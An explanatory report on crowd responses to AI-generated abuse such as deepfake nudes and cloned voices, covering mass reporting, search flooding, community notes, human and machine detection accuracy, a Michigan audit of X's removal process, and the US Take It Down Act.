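# How crowds respond to AI-generated abuse: mass reporting, search flooding, community notes and volunteer takedowns

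## What crowds do about AI-generated abuse, and how to judge whether it works

Synthetic abuse is harm done to people with AI-generated or AI-altered images, video, audio or text. It includes sexual images of someone who never posed for them, cloned voices used to beg relatives for money, and videos of politicians giving speeches they never gave. Much of it spreads on social media, where users often see it before the platform's staff or a regulator does. Some of these users act together to report posts in large numbers, bury abusive search results under harmless material, write corrections, or organise removals.

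Most AI-made media is not abuse. In *The spread of synthetic media on X*, Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024) looked at posts from 2022 and 2023 that users had identified as AI-generated. Most were harmless, often jokes, and one of the most viral showed the video-game character Princess Peach playing golf. A crowd fighting abuse therefore has to judge whether an item hurts someone, not just whether AI made it.

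Nobody knows how much synthetic abuse exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. It also says systematic data are scarce, partly because embarrassment and fear of further harm keep people from reporting abuse.

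### Deception and violation

Synthetic abuse does two kinds of harm, and they call for different remedies. One is deception, which depends on people believing the fake. A scammer using a cloned voice gets money only if a relative takes it for the real person, and a fake speech misleads only the voters who think the candidate gave it. If they learn the truth in time, most of the harm goes away.

Violation is the use of a person's face, body or voice in a way that person never agreed to, and it remains when every viewer knows the content is fake. The main case is non-consensual intimate imagery: sexual images of a real person, genuine or AI-made, created or shared without that person's consent. Many of the makers do not try to deceive. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) points out that many "nudifying" programs, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, stamp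 their output "AI-generated" or "FAKE". It quotes a maker of such images who thought a woman could simply say that it wasn't her and so suffer no damage, then counters with the documented effects: psychological harm, lost reputation, financial cost, and women's withdrawal from online life.

In *Reframing Deepfakes*, the legal scholar Rothman (2026) reaches a similar division by asking whether the person shown in a realistic fake authorised it and whether it deceives the public. An authorised fake may still deceive, as when a film star licenses a digital double that fools the audience. An unauthorised fake may humiliate the person it shows even if it is obviously fake, and in Rothman's view this injury to dignity exists even where nobody is deceived, though its scale may differ.

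*Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026), a work of moral philosophy, argues that a pornographic deepfake can wrong a person even if nobody but its maker ever learns of it. Kirkpatrick borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which a man makes such a fake from photographs a woman has put online, using technology that guarantees it will stay secret. The fake deceives nobody and changes nothing in her life, yet many people feel that he has wronged her. Kirkpatrick explains this by saying that we each have an interest in deciding who may do what with our likeness, and the man has overridden hers. Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers won't share the intuition and that argument may not persuade them. If this view is right, crowds can't undo the wrong of making the image, and removing it only prevents the further harm of people seeing it.

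Public opinion draws much the same distinction. *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) found that a label saying "this is fictional" made Americans judge non-sexual fakes much less harshly but did not change their judgement of pornographic ones. The study measured what people condemn, which is not quite the same as measuring who gets hurt.

Neither half of the distinction holds perfectly. Corrections do not always undo deception. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake confession, and most still relied on it when judging guilt, including people who had read a warning and believed it. The way the experimenters framed the task may partly explain this. A sexual fake can also deceive as well as violate. The women in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) feared above all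 that a fake would spread fast and pass as credible evidence, but they also said society blames women for such images even when people know they are fake. A correction could ease the fear that people will believe the fake, but it would do little about the blame.

So the natural remedy is correction for deception and removal or reduced visibility for violation. Removal also stops deception, but it can do more harm than a correction because some unauthorised fakes are satire or political comment that the public has good reason to see.

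### The four methods

In mass reporting, many users report the same post or account to a platform at about the same time, hoping the company will remove it quickly. Since removal takes the content out of view, the method can address both violation and deception. Organisers can also misuse it to get lawful content removed or silence its author, which is known as coordinated false reporting. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of why people report posts, mentions fans of Chinese celebrities who did this to their idols' critics on the social network Weibo.

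Search flooding means posting a lot of harmless material under a name or hashtag so that abusive posts are harder to find, as Taylor Swift's fans did in January 2024 when AI-made sexual images of her spread on X. It doesn't delete the images, but fewer people come across them, which gives the victim some relief from the violation. It also doesn't correct people who already believe a fake is real.

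Community Notes is X's programme in which users write and rate short corrections that can appear under a post. Contributors called raters judge whether a proposed note is helpful. The system then selects notes by bridging, which means it favours notes approved by people who usually disagree over notes with the most votes. Since 2025 X has also admitted AI note writers, which are automated accounts that propose notes for human raters to judge. Notes can counter deception, but they can do very little about the violation of the person shown, because the image stays up with the note underneath.

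A volunteer takedown network is an organised group of unpaid people who search for abusive material and ask platforms, web hosts and search engines to remove it. It mainly addresses the violation that victims suffer. It can also take over work that otherwise falls on victims. Ding and Suresh observe that many victims lack the money or strength for a long series of removal requests. In the European Union, some organisations that do similar work have formal status as trusted flaggers, and the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to prioritise their reports.

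### From finding a post to dealing with its copies

Each method depends on the same five steps: someone finds the content, someone judges it, someone with power over the platform decides what to do, someone enforces the decision, and someone deals with the copies. A failure at any step can undo the work done at the others.

| Step | Mass reporting | Search flooding | Community Notes | Volunteer takedown network |
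|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Users | Users | Users | Volunteers |
| Judging | Users, within categories the platform wrote | Users | Raters | Volunteers |
| Deciding | Platform | Platform's search ranking | Platform's formula, applied to raters' verdicts | Platform, web host or search engine |
| Enforcing | Platform removes or restricts the post | Ranking pushes the post down; the post stays up | Platform displays the note; the post stays up | Platform, host or search engine removes the page or link |
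| Copies | Fresh reports, or the platform's image matching | Flooding hides only copies under the same name or hashtag | Platform adds the note to matching posts | Volunteers search again, or the platform matches images |

Users find nearly all of the AI-generated abuse and do most of the judging, while companies decide what to do about it and enforce those decisions. How far the crowd's judgement binds the company varies.

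Reports hardly bind the company at all. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, described the report button, or flag, as a very thin form of communication. It registers an objection, usually in terms the company has chosen, and users can't see what happens next. They also noted that flags let the company present its own decision as the wish of its community. According to *Cleaning Up the Streets*, in 2023 Facebook let users follow their reports on a dashboard, whereas YouTube told them nothing about the outcome. Some reports also carry more weight than others. In 2014 YouTube announced a list of "super flaggers" who could report up to twenty videos at a time, which included a counter-terrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police.

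Community notes give the company less discretion. X promises to show a note once enough contributors from different points of view have rated it helpful, and its staff cannot edit the text. The company still has power over the result because its employees design the system. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares X's programme with similar ones at Meta, TikTok and YouTube. All four companies say they use a version of X's formula, but only X publishes the code and data that outsiders need to check whether a company follows its own rule.

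Companies also write the rules that a crowd appeals to. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read the policies of 40 popular social media platforms for *Governance of AI-Generated Content* and found that just over two-thirds explicitly stated how they govern AI-generated material. On the rest, a user who objects to a synthetic image has to base the complaint on a general rule.

Legislators have begun to limit the companies' discretion. Since May 2026, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of someone reporting them as non-consensual. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that the law applies only to the sites that distribute the images, not to the tools that make them.

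Crowds are weakest at catching copies, because only the platform sees every upload. Platforms usually use a perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits it. A company that keeps the hash of a removed image can recognise that image when someone uploads it again, but not a new fake of the same woman, which anyone with a nudifying program can make in minutes. For notes, Meta's *Community Notes* page says that contributors decide whether a note also belongs on identical or nearly identical posts, and Meta then attaches it.

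### Five tests

Coverage, the share of harmful items that a method reaches, is hard to measure because researchers can usually count only the items that somebody noticed. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, for instance, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) calculate how often raters reach agreement on posts that already have at least one proposed note. This figure is useful, but it leaves out misleading posts for which nobody wrote a note. If raters reached agreement on a third of the posts with notes, and only half of all misleading posts ever received one, coverage would be one in six at most. The total is even harder to know for intimate images, because many circulate in private groups and many victims never come forward.

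The speed of a response should be judged against how fast the post spreads. A correction that arrives after twelve hours is early if the post has barely begun to spread, but if the post got 90% of its views in the first ten hours, the correction can reach at most a tenth of the audience. The most informative measure is therefore the share of views that came before the action. With images that violate someone, viewers may also have saved a copy before a late removal and can post it again.

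A measure of accuracy should count wrongful actions as well as missed abuse. Crawford and Gillespie open with a case in which Facebook users reported a still of two men kissing, from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, as graphic sexual content. The company removed it, then apologised and put it back. Intimate images of adults are especially hard to judge because whether they are abusive depends on consent, which the picture doesn't show. A crowd may be right that an image is sexual and AI-made and still not know whether the woman in it agreed. A stranger who finds a sexual image of a child can report it without further inquiry, because any such image is illegal.

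Resistance to manipulation is how much effort it takes to make a method produce the wrong result on purpose. People can coordinate false reports, or a small group or the platform itself can capture the process, gaining control over the outcomes of something meant to belong to a broad public. A method can look accurate for years because nobody has had a strong reason to attack it, so a good record in quiet times is weak evidence of how it will perform during a contested election or a war.

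Persistence is whether the result lasts. In February 2018, Reddit banned its forum for face-swapped pornography, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, and many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a site built for the purpose. That site stayed online until May 2025, when a company that supplied an essential service cut it off. Ding and colleagues compare the effort to whack-a-mole, since another image, model or app soon replaces each one that goes down.

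The tests conflict with one another. Removing a post after a handful of reports improves speed and coverage but makes it easy to silence an opponent. A platform that waits for broad agreement, as note systems do, is harder to fool but slower to act. The right balance depends on the harm. A day's delay may be acceptable for a doubtful political video if it helps get the answer right, but when classmates are passing round a fake nude of a woman, most of the damage may happen in that day.

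### What oversight means

Oversight here means being able to notice harmful AI outputs, have them corrected, and influence the system that made them. Chrysidis and colleagues use the phrase "community-driven oversight" in connection with Community Notes, and it fits the first two abilities. But neither adding a note to a fake video nor removing the video changes the program that generated it. Ding and Suresh object that measures aimed only at distribution leave survivors facing an unchecked stream of new images.

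Whether a crowd can get an AI generator changed depends largely on who runs it. When one company operates the system and can alter it, the public can at least direct complaints to that company, as it did when the chatbot Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of women and girls on X in the winter of 2025–26. But developers of open-weight models publish the model files, so anyone can run a copy at home and remove the safeguards. After Civitai, a site that hosts image models, banned models depicting real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another host, Hugging Face.

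## Can a crowd tell what is AI-generated?

Somebody has to recognise a fake before users can report or correct it. Someone who writes a community note on a video of an explosion must know that the explosion never happened, and the people who rate the note must be able to check. Users who report a post under a platform's rule on synthetic media also have to judge whether it is fake, as do volunteers who ask a web host to remove an impersonation. Some trust their own eyes and ears, while others run a detection program or ask a chatbot.

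Victims can usually tell that a picture of them is fake. A woman who finds a nude picture of herself that she never posed for knows it is fake. It hardly matters whether strangers could tell, because they need to know whether she consented, and she can tell them. The word of the person shown is less reliable when that person has a reason to lie. A politician caught on a genuine recording, for example, can call it a deepfake. Strangers have to work out for themselves whether images and recordings of speeches, wars and disasters are real.

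### What a majority vote can add

The mathematical case for asking a crowd goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, about groups voting on a question with one right answer, such as whether a video is real or AI-made. The theorem assumes that each voter is equally likely to be right and that their errors are independent, meaning one person's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. The probability that a majority of 101 voters is right is then the sum of the probabilities of every outcome in which at least 51 of them are. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if each voter is right more than half the time, and 0 if each is right less than half the time.

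| Each person is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | about 75% | about 98% |
| 45% of the time | about 37% | about 16% |

So a large crowd can turn modest skill into near-certainty, but it can do the same with a modest tendency to be fooled.

All of this depends on people judging independently, which is rare online. If 101 people copy the first confident reply, there is only one vote, and the crowd is right 60% of the time. If they all put the picture through the same detector and believe the answer, the majority is exactly as accurate as the detector. Partial copying also removes much of the benefit of a crowd. When the errors of any two voters have a correlation of *r*, a crowd of *n* people carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.2, 101 people are equivalent to about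 five independent voters, and a majority of five is right only 68% of the time. Recruiting more people barely helps, because at that correlation the formula never gives more than five, however large the crowd.

People can also share errors without speaking to one another, because some fakes are more convincing than others. Suppose half the items are easy, and each person judges them correctly 80% of the time, while half are hard, and each person judges them correctly only 40% of the time. Each person's average accuracy is 60%. But a majority vote of 101 people gets nearly all the easy items right and about 2% of the hard ones, so the crowd's overall accuracy is 51%, lower than that of one person working alone.

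### How well people do alone

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, puts average accuracy at 55.5%, with a margin of error that includes guessing. Accuracy was highest for voices (62%), followed by video (57%), still images (53%) and text (52%). *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), a later meta-analysis of still faces, found an accuracy of 56.1% across 36 studies and that people judged real faces more accurately than fake ones.

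Diel and colleagues stopped searching for papers in October 2024, before Google released its video generator Veo 3 and OpenAI released Sora 2. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested clips from both, along with Midjourney. They showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each, half of them real, of ordinary scenes about health, the environment and entertainment. Participants were right 62.5% of the time. On average, they predicted their own scores almost exactly, but individual predictions were often far too high or too low. They also overestimated their rank relative to other people by an average of 13 percentile points. People who were more certain than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the clips, so following the most confident person in a thread could mislead the rest.

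In a smaller experiment, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge 36 silent clips, and they were right 60% of the time overall. Viewers recognised 79% of clips that a program had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. If viewers recognised every Veo clip only 43% of the time, a bigger crowd would do worse in a majority vote than a smaller one.

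How well people identify AI-generated still images depends heavily on which fakes the researchers pick. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used difficult Midjourney pictures, and its 165 users scored 54%. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 participants averaged 85.2% on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, with lower scores among older people and phone users. Scores can also vary this widely within one experiment. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Korshunov and Marcel in which viewers recognised 71% of the easy deepfake videos and 25% of the very difficult ones. A similar split made the imaginary crowd of 101 useless, and a campaigner who wants to deceive people will naturally post the difficult kind.

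Whether a cloned voice sounds like a particular person is a separate question from whether it sounds human. Barrington and colleagues tested clones of more than 200 speakers, according to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026). *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly judged whether a recording was AI-generated about 60% of the time. Results on detecting AI-generated voices vary. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners did worse than chance on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, often hearing human recordings as artificial. But *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people performed significantly above chance with both voices and faces.

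### What happens when researchers pool the answers

In the best-known comparison of people with a machine, *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Groh, Epstein and colleagues had 15,016 participants judge authentic videos and deepfakes. People were about as accurate as the leading detection model of the time, but they made different kinds of mistakes. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports the accuracy as 66% for people, 65% for the model, and 73% for people who could revise their answer after seeing the model's estimate. Its own participants, who weren't told to look for deepfakes, were 51% accurate. Most people scrolling through a feed aren't looking for deepfakes either, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

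Pooling listeners' answers can work very well. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, cited below as *Warning*, used a score on which 50% means guessing and 100% means perfect separation of real from fake. Individual listeners scored about 75%. Averaging all the answers for each clip raised the score to about 95%, level with the best automated detectors. The theorem would predict this if most clips gave listeners at least a slight hint.

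*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) reports a much worse result with video. Ten paid workers judged each clip, with 48 clips drawn from a 2022 research collection and 48 from a 2024 one. In each set, 12 clips were authentic and 36 had altered sound, pictures or both.

| | One worker | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Altered clips missed, 2024 collection | 55% | 72% |
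| Altered clips missed, 2022 collection | 37% | 44% |
| Authentic clips called altered, either collection | 22.5% | 8% |

Voting cut false alarms by nearly two-thirds but increased misses. This was partly because the researchers counted a five-to-five tie as "authentic", but mainly because most workers missed the same clips, and no way of counting votes can identify a fake that hardly anyone noticed. Giving more weight to reliable workers reduced misses to 64% and 33% but raised false alarms to 25% and 17%. With so few clips, these changes could be due to chance.

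The closest thing to a natural experiment is r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members debate whether pictures and videos are AI-made. In some posts, the submitter knows the answer and challenges the others to find it. After 12 hours, a bot summarises the community's view and then reveals the answer. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, examined 285 such posts and found that the community was right on 72.3% of them, compared with the 58% it would have scored by answering "real" every time.

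Larger groups seemed to be more accurate. When at least four people explained their reasoning (27 posts), the majority of them was right 85% of the time, compared with 45% when three people did (20 posts). But both samples are small, and later commenters can read earlier comments. Elmas did not measure how much commenters copied each other, so it is unclear how many independent opinions the 72% represents.

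### Real footage dismissed as AI-made

Members of r/RealOrAI erred in the opposite direction from the paid workers, calling a third of the real posts AI-made and missing a fifth of the AI-made ones. Over the year, the odds that they would call a real post AI-made rose by about 16% a month, while their overall accuracy stayed roughly level. Elmas can't say whether better generators, changing habits or a different mix of posts caused this.

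Whether people suspect AI also depends on what a video shows. Viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI, perhaps because striking scenery now looks artificial. The researchers describe a general bias towards suspecting AI, but in their data participants answered "AI" slightly less than half the time.

People also have reasons to want political footage to be fake. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, examined 1,200 posts that mentioned AI in connection with the war in Gaza for *How The Specter of AI Has Distracted from The Reality* (2024). It found that 62% of the posts from the war's first weeks that discussed a specific authentic image or video falsely called it AI-generated. Some users dismissed footage of Palestinian casualties this way, and others dismissed evidence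 of the Hamas attacks of 7 October.

*Disconnected from reality* (Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright, 2024), a similar analysis of the 2024 US election, covered 300 posts and found that users misidentified content 52% of the time, more often by calling real material fake than the reverse. Since ISD selected posts that already mentioned AI, neither figure measures how often ordinary viewers reject real footage, but both describe the people most likely to start a campaign against a supposed fake.

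This error helps people dismiss real evidence against them, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. It also hurts people who post real footage, since a crowd convinced that the footage is fake may report them or attach a correction to their post.

### What detectors and chatbots change

Many users now ask software whether an image is AI-generated. Chrysidis and colleagues found that notes on X often link to answers from the chatbots Grok and ChatGPT as evidence that an image is synthetic. They tested three specialised detectors and three general-purpose AI models on about 21,700 images from X, half AI-made and half real pictures with misleading captions. The detectors were right 58% to 62% of the time and the general models 66% to 70%. All three general models were smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best tools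 now perform. The image labels also came partly from the notes, and manual checks suggested that about one in ten was wrong.

The tests used equal numbers of real and AI-made images, which makes the tools look more reliable than they would be where AI-made images are less common. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate of the six, caught 55% of the AI-made images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. At those rates, if a user checks 1,000 images and 100 are AI-made, the model flags 55 AI-made images and 135 real ones, so about seven out of ten flags are wrong. That share will be lower for a user who only checks pictures that already look suspicious, but real photographs could still be flagged.

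Detection tools also trade off false alarms against missed fakes. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, by Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), the news-rating company NewsGuard ran 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war through five detectors. ScamAI called six of them AI-generated. Hive and Sightengine accepted all 15 as real, but they were also the worst at spotting versions that NewsGuard had altered with AI to change their meaning. Sightengine caught only five of those 15. The sample is small, but the head of another detection company, ZeroGPT, said that resizing and compression can make a real picture look synthetic to the software. The images crowds handle often go through both as people repost them.

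A detector's percentage can persuade people even when it is wrong. After rumours that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died in a missile strike, he posted a video of himself in a café. Users circulated a result from Hive that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated. The score was apparently high because someone had lightly edited or filtered the video. During the US election, as Jacobs and colleagues describe, a post with five million views showed a detector giving a 98% probability that a phone call between Joe Biden and Kamala Harris was fake. People who shared that screenshot as confirmation were repeating one user's claim, and the company behind the detector said that user had tested a different clip.

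Groh and colleagues had already seen a milder form of this in their experiment, where a wrong estimate from the model often made people less accurate. A tool helps a crowd most when it makes different mistakes from the people using it and they still judge for themselves. If everyone relies on Grok, they will all miss the fakes that it misses.

### Looking for the source

People do badly when they inspect the picture itself. Over 70% of the reasoned comments on r/RealOrAI pointed to visible or audible details, such as a warped hand or an odd shadow, and users in the election study also relied on hands, reflections and lettering. Such clues can help. In Kim and Kim's experiment, phone users who looked at skin and surface texture scored about four percentage points higher than those who didn't. But the clues go out of date as generators improve. The detector RINE, which also works from traces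 in the image, detected 75% of AI-made images from early 2023 and 39% of those from late 2025.

Crowds have a better chance when they ask where the item came from. One member may find the same photograph in a newspaper from ten years ago, another may live on the street in the video, and a third may notice that no other camera filmed an event with thousands of witnesses. Only one person has to find the evidence, and everyone else can then follow the link and check it. In the Netanyahu case, other pictures of the same café showed that the video was genuine. Chrysidis and colleagues reproduce a note that exposed an AI-made image by comparing the building in it with satellite pictures of the place.

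On r/RealOrAI, only 3.9% of reasoned comments traced an item to an outside source, but 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole threads mentioned such evidence. Some increase is expected because a summary covers many comments, but arguments about whether the scene was plausible rose only from 20.7% to 22.7%, so the summaries seem to give more weight to evidence about sources. Elmas infers that one decisive find can settle a discussion. However, he did not measure how often each kind of argument was right, and the forum's rules discourage members from looking up the answer to a challenge.

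Tracing an image's source also catches misleading images made without AI. Real pictures with false captions made up 60% of the misleading images in Chrysidis and colleagues' collection, and a crowd that checks only whether AI made a picture will miss them. Labels on AI-generated images can encourage this mistake. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,354 people for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* and found that these labels made participants less likely to believe false claims shown with labelled images, but more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made ones. The labels also made participants more hesitant about true claims shown with labelled AI images.

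A search that finds no source doesn't show whether a video is AI-generated, because neither a new AI-generated video nor genuine footage that a witness has just uploaded has an earlier version to find. Elmas also warns that a convincing but mistaken claim about the source can dominate a thread as easily as a correct one. Members can guard against this by opening the link before they repeat what it is supposed to show.

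## Mass reporting: how a report becomes a removal

Reporting a post is the quickest way for users to act against one they consider abusive. Taylor Swift's fans reported posts in large numbers while they flooded X's search results. Every report enters a process that the company designs and runs mostly out of public view. Whether a thousand reports achieve more than one depends on how that process works and on what the law requires the company to do when it receives a report.

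### From the report button to a decision

The user starts by picking a category, such as harassment, nudity or impersonation, from a menu on the post or a form in the help pages. The category can determine which rule a reviewer applies, so a report in the wrong one may fail even if the post is plainly abusive. The right category can be hard to find. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms in May 2026 for *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* and found a way to report AI-made intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. Bluesky put the option under "Adult content" and offered it only to people with an account. Snapchat's app had no option for deepfakes, and TikTok had one in an online form but apparently not in the app.

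The report then joins a queue. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has said it prioritizes posts for review by how severe the harm is, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break its rules. Software does much of this sorting, known as triage, and on large platforms it can also remove a post or close a report without human review. Companies describe this stage only in outline and don't publish how much weight each factor gets, so outsiders have to infer it from what happens to particular posts.

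A reported post usually stays up while the platform reviews it. *Mapping the Burden* (2026), from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, found that the dominant platforms keep images reported as non-consensual visible during review, when they could hide them first and restore any that turn out to be legitimate.

Next, a person or a program compares the post with the rule. An intimate image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so it matters who reported it and what they wrote. It is often unclear whether a human made the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to submit a record of each moderation action, called a statement of reasons, to a public database and to publish summary reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites earlier findings that X, Facebook and Instagram described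 heavy use of fully automated moderation in their summaries but recorded the actions in the database as not fully automated.

If the company finds a violation, it may delete the post, show it to fewer people, block it in one country or suspend the account. In the EU, it must give the author its reasons and tell the person who reported the post what it decided. Either of them can appeal to the company and then take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision doesn't bind the company. Elsewhere, the company largely decides what to tell them and whether they can appeal.

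The European database can't show how often reports lead to action. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million statements of reasons from the eight largest social media platforms for the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day. The statements also cover actions that companies took on their own initiative, and they leave out rejected reports, because companies submit statements only when they act. The statements don't identify the post, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a campaign of reports brought down a particular video.

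### What a thousand reports can do

Meta tells users in its help pages that the number of reports doesn't determine whether it removes a post, because reviewers check the post against its rules. If so, mass reporting shouldn't get a post removed unless it breaks those rules, in which case one report should be enough.

A large number of reports may still move a post up the review queue, though this is an inference. It is hard to confirm because many people have usually seen a heavily reported post, and Meta says it treats fast spread as a reason to review a post sooner. If such a post is removed, the cause may be the reports, the number of views, a journalist's phone call or a letter from the victim's lawyer.

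Many reports also give reviewers more chances to get it right, provided that the company examines each report separately. Suppose each report has an independent 5% chance of leading to removal. The chance that fifty reports all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the crowd succeeds about 92% of the time. If the company merges the fifty reports into one case, the chance of removal stays at 5%. Separate review also helps people who want a lawful post removed and are hoping for one careless reviewer.

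On some sites, enough reports can trigger a removal automatically. Volunteer moderators on Reddit can set a tool called AutoModerator to hide a post after a chosen number of reports, before any moderator has looked at it. The largest platforms don't publish a threshold like this for ordinary posts, and no published experiment seems to have tested for one directly by posting identical images and varying only the number of reports.

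### The Michigan test of X

The best evidence on what happens to reports of fake nudes comes from the University of Michigan. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of asking X to remove the same pictures. The researchers used an image generator to make nude pictures of five women who don't exist, and ran facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures with popular pornographic hashtags, making 50 posts. The researchers waited at least ten days before reporting anything, to see whether X would find the posts by itself, but it didn't.

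The researchers then posed as the women in the pictures and reported each post once through X's online forms. They reported the 25 posts on five of the accounts as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules prohibit, and the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The nudity message began "This is a photo of me" and the copyright message began "I own the copyright to this photo". Both said that the writer did not consent to the post and wanted it removed immediately. The researchers also added some legal wording to the copyright message after X responded to a shorter version in a trial run by asking for more information.

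X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright within 25 hours. Removals took 20.3 hours on average, and the fastest took about 13. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts and emailed them a copy of the complaint. It removed none of the 25 posts reported as non-consensual nudity in the three weeks the researchers watched, and it neither penalised nor contacted the accounts that had posted them.

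X seems to have handled the copyright reports in batches, since all the posts showing the same woman disappeared within minutes of one another. But it didn't look for copies. In a trial run, a second copy of a reported picture stayed online even when the same account had posted both.

The test was small. If X judged the 25 nudity reports independently, it would be unlikely to remove none of the posts (less than a 5% chance) unless its removal rate for such posts was below about 11%. If it handled the reports in five batches, one for each woman, it made only five decisions, and the same reasoning rules out only removal rates above 45%. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the two groups.

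A more serious doubt is that some of the reports may have failed an identity check that a real victim would have passed. X's form for non-consensual nudity, unlike its copyright form, required an official identity document, and an invented woman has no genuine one. X didn't tell the researchers that any report had failed for this reason.

The test also can't show the effect of mass reporting, because each post was reported only once. The posts averaged eight views, so a company that prioritizes fast-spreading posts would have had little reason to hurry. Low reach can't be the whole explanation, since the copyright posts had just as few views and came down within a day. But a fake that has reached millions and drawn thousands of reports might get a very different response. All five invented women were young and white, and the researchers tested only one platform.

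X has since changed its reporting forms. By May 2026, according to Indicator, users could report content under the Take It Down Act from a menu in the app. There seems to be no later audit of whether X or any other platform removes reported deepfakes, so the Michigan figures describe X in 2024 and may not describe it now.

### Why the copyright reports worked

In both groups, a woman told X that a nude picture of her was online without her consent, but X risked more by ignoring a copyright report. A US law known as Section 230 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, but not from copyright claims. For those, a platform depends on a separate "safe harbor" in the DMCA, which it keeps only if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. Nearly every platform runs a copyright removal process because, without the safe harbor, infringement claims could ruin the company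 (Techdirt, 2026). In 2024, no federal law required X to remove a fake nude of an adult.

X also seems to have barely checked the copyright claims. It removed 25 pictures at the request of five invented people, although the claims were probably invalid because American law generally gives no copyright in a picture made entirely by AI. Qiwei, the lead author, said in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies." The experiment supports the point about legal pressure for copyright claims, but the doubt about identity documents makes the point about X's own policies less certain.

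Copyright is still a poor tool for most victims. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman may own a selfie but not a picture her former partner took. What she owns in a fake is even less clear. She also has to give her name and street address, which X passes on to the person who posted the image. Fans can't file these notices for her unless she authorises them and owns the rights.

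### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gave legal force to reports of intimate images. It made publishing such images without consent a federal crime and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The removal requirement applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host user material, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. Email and broadband services are exempt.

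A removal request must contain a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person shown believes in good faith that it is not consensual. The Act doesn't require a street address or make the platform send the complaint to the uploader. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. Because this duty begins only with a request, an image can be online for months before the law requires anyone to act.

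The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from an earlier statute that requires nudity or sexual conduct, so a fake that puts a woman in a bikini doesn't qualify. The criminal part covers only fakes that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from an authentic image. The removal part doesn't repeat that test, so a fake nude with "FAKE" stamped across it may still qualify for removal.

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. This addresses the problem the Michigan researchers found in their trial run, where each copy needed its own report. But the law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), notes that it is unclear what counts as reasonable. It is also debatable whether a cropped or recoloured copy is "identical", and a new fake made from the same photograph needs a new request.

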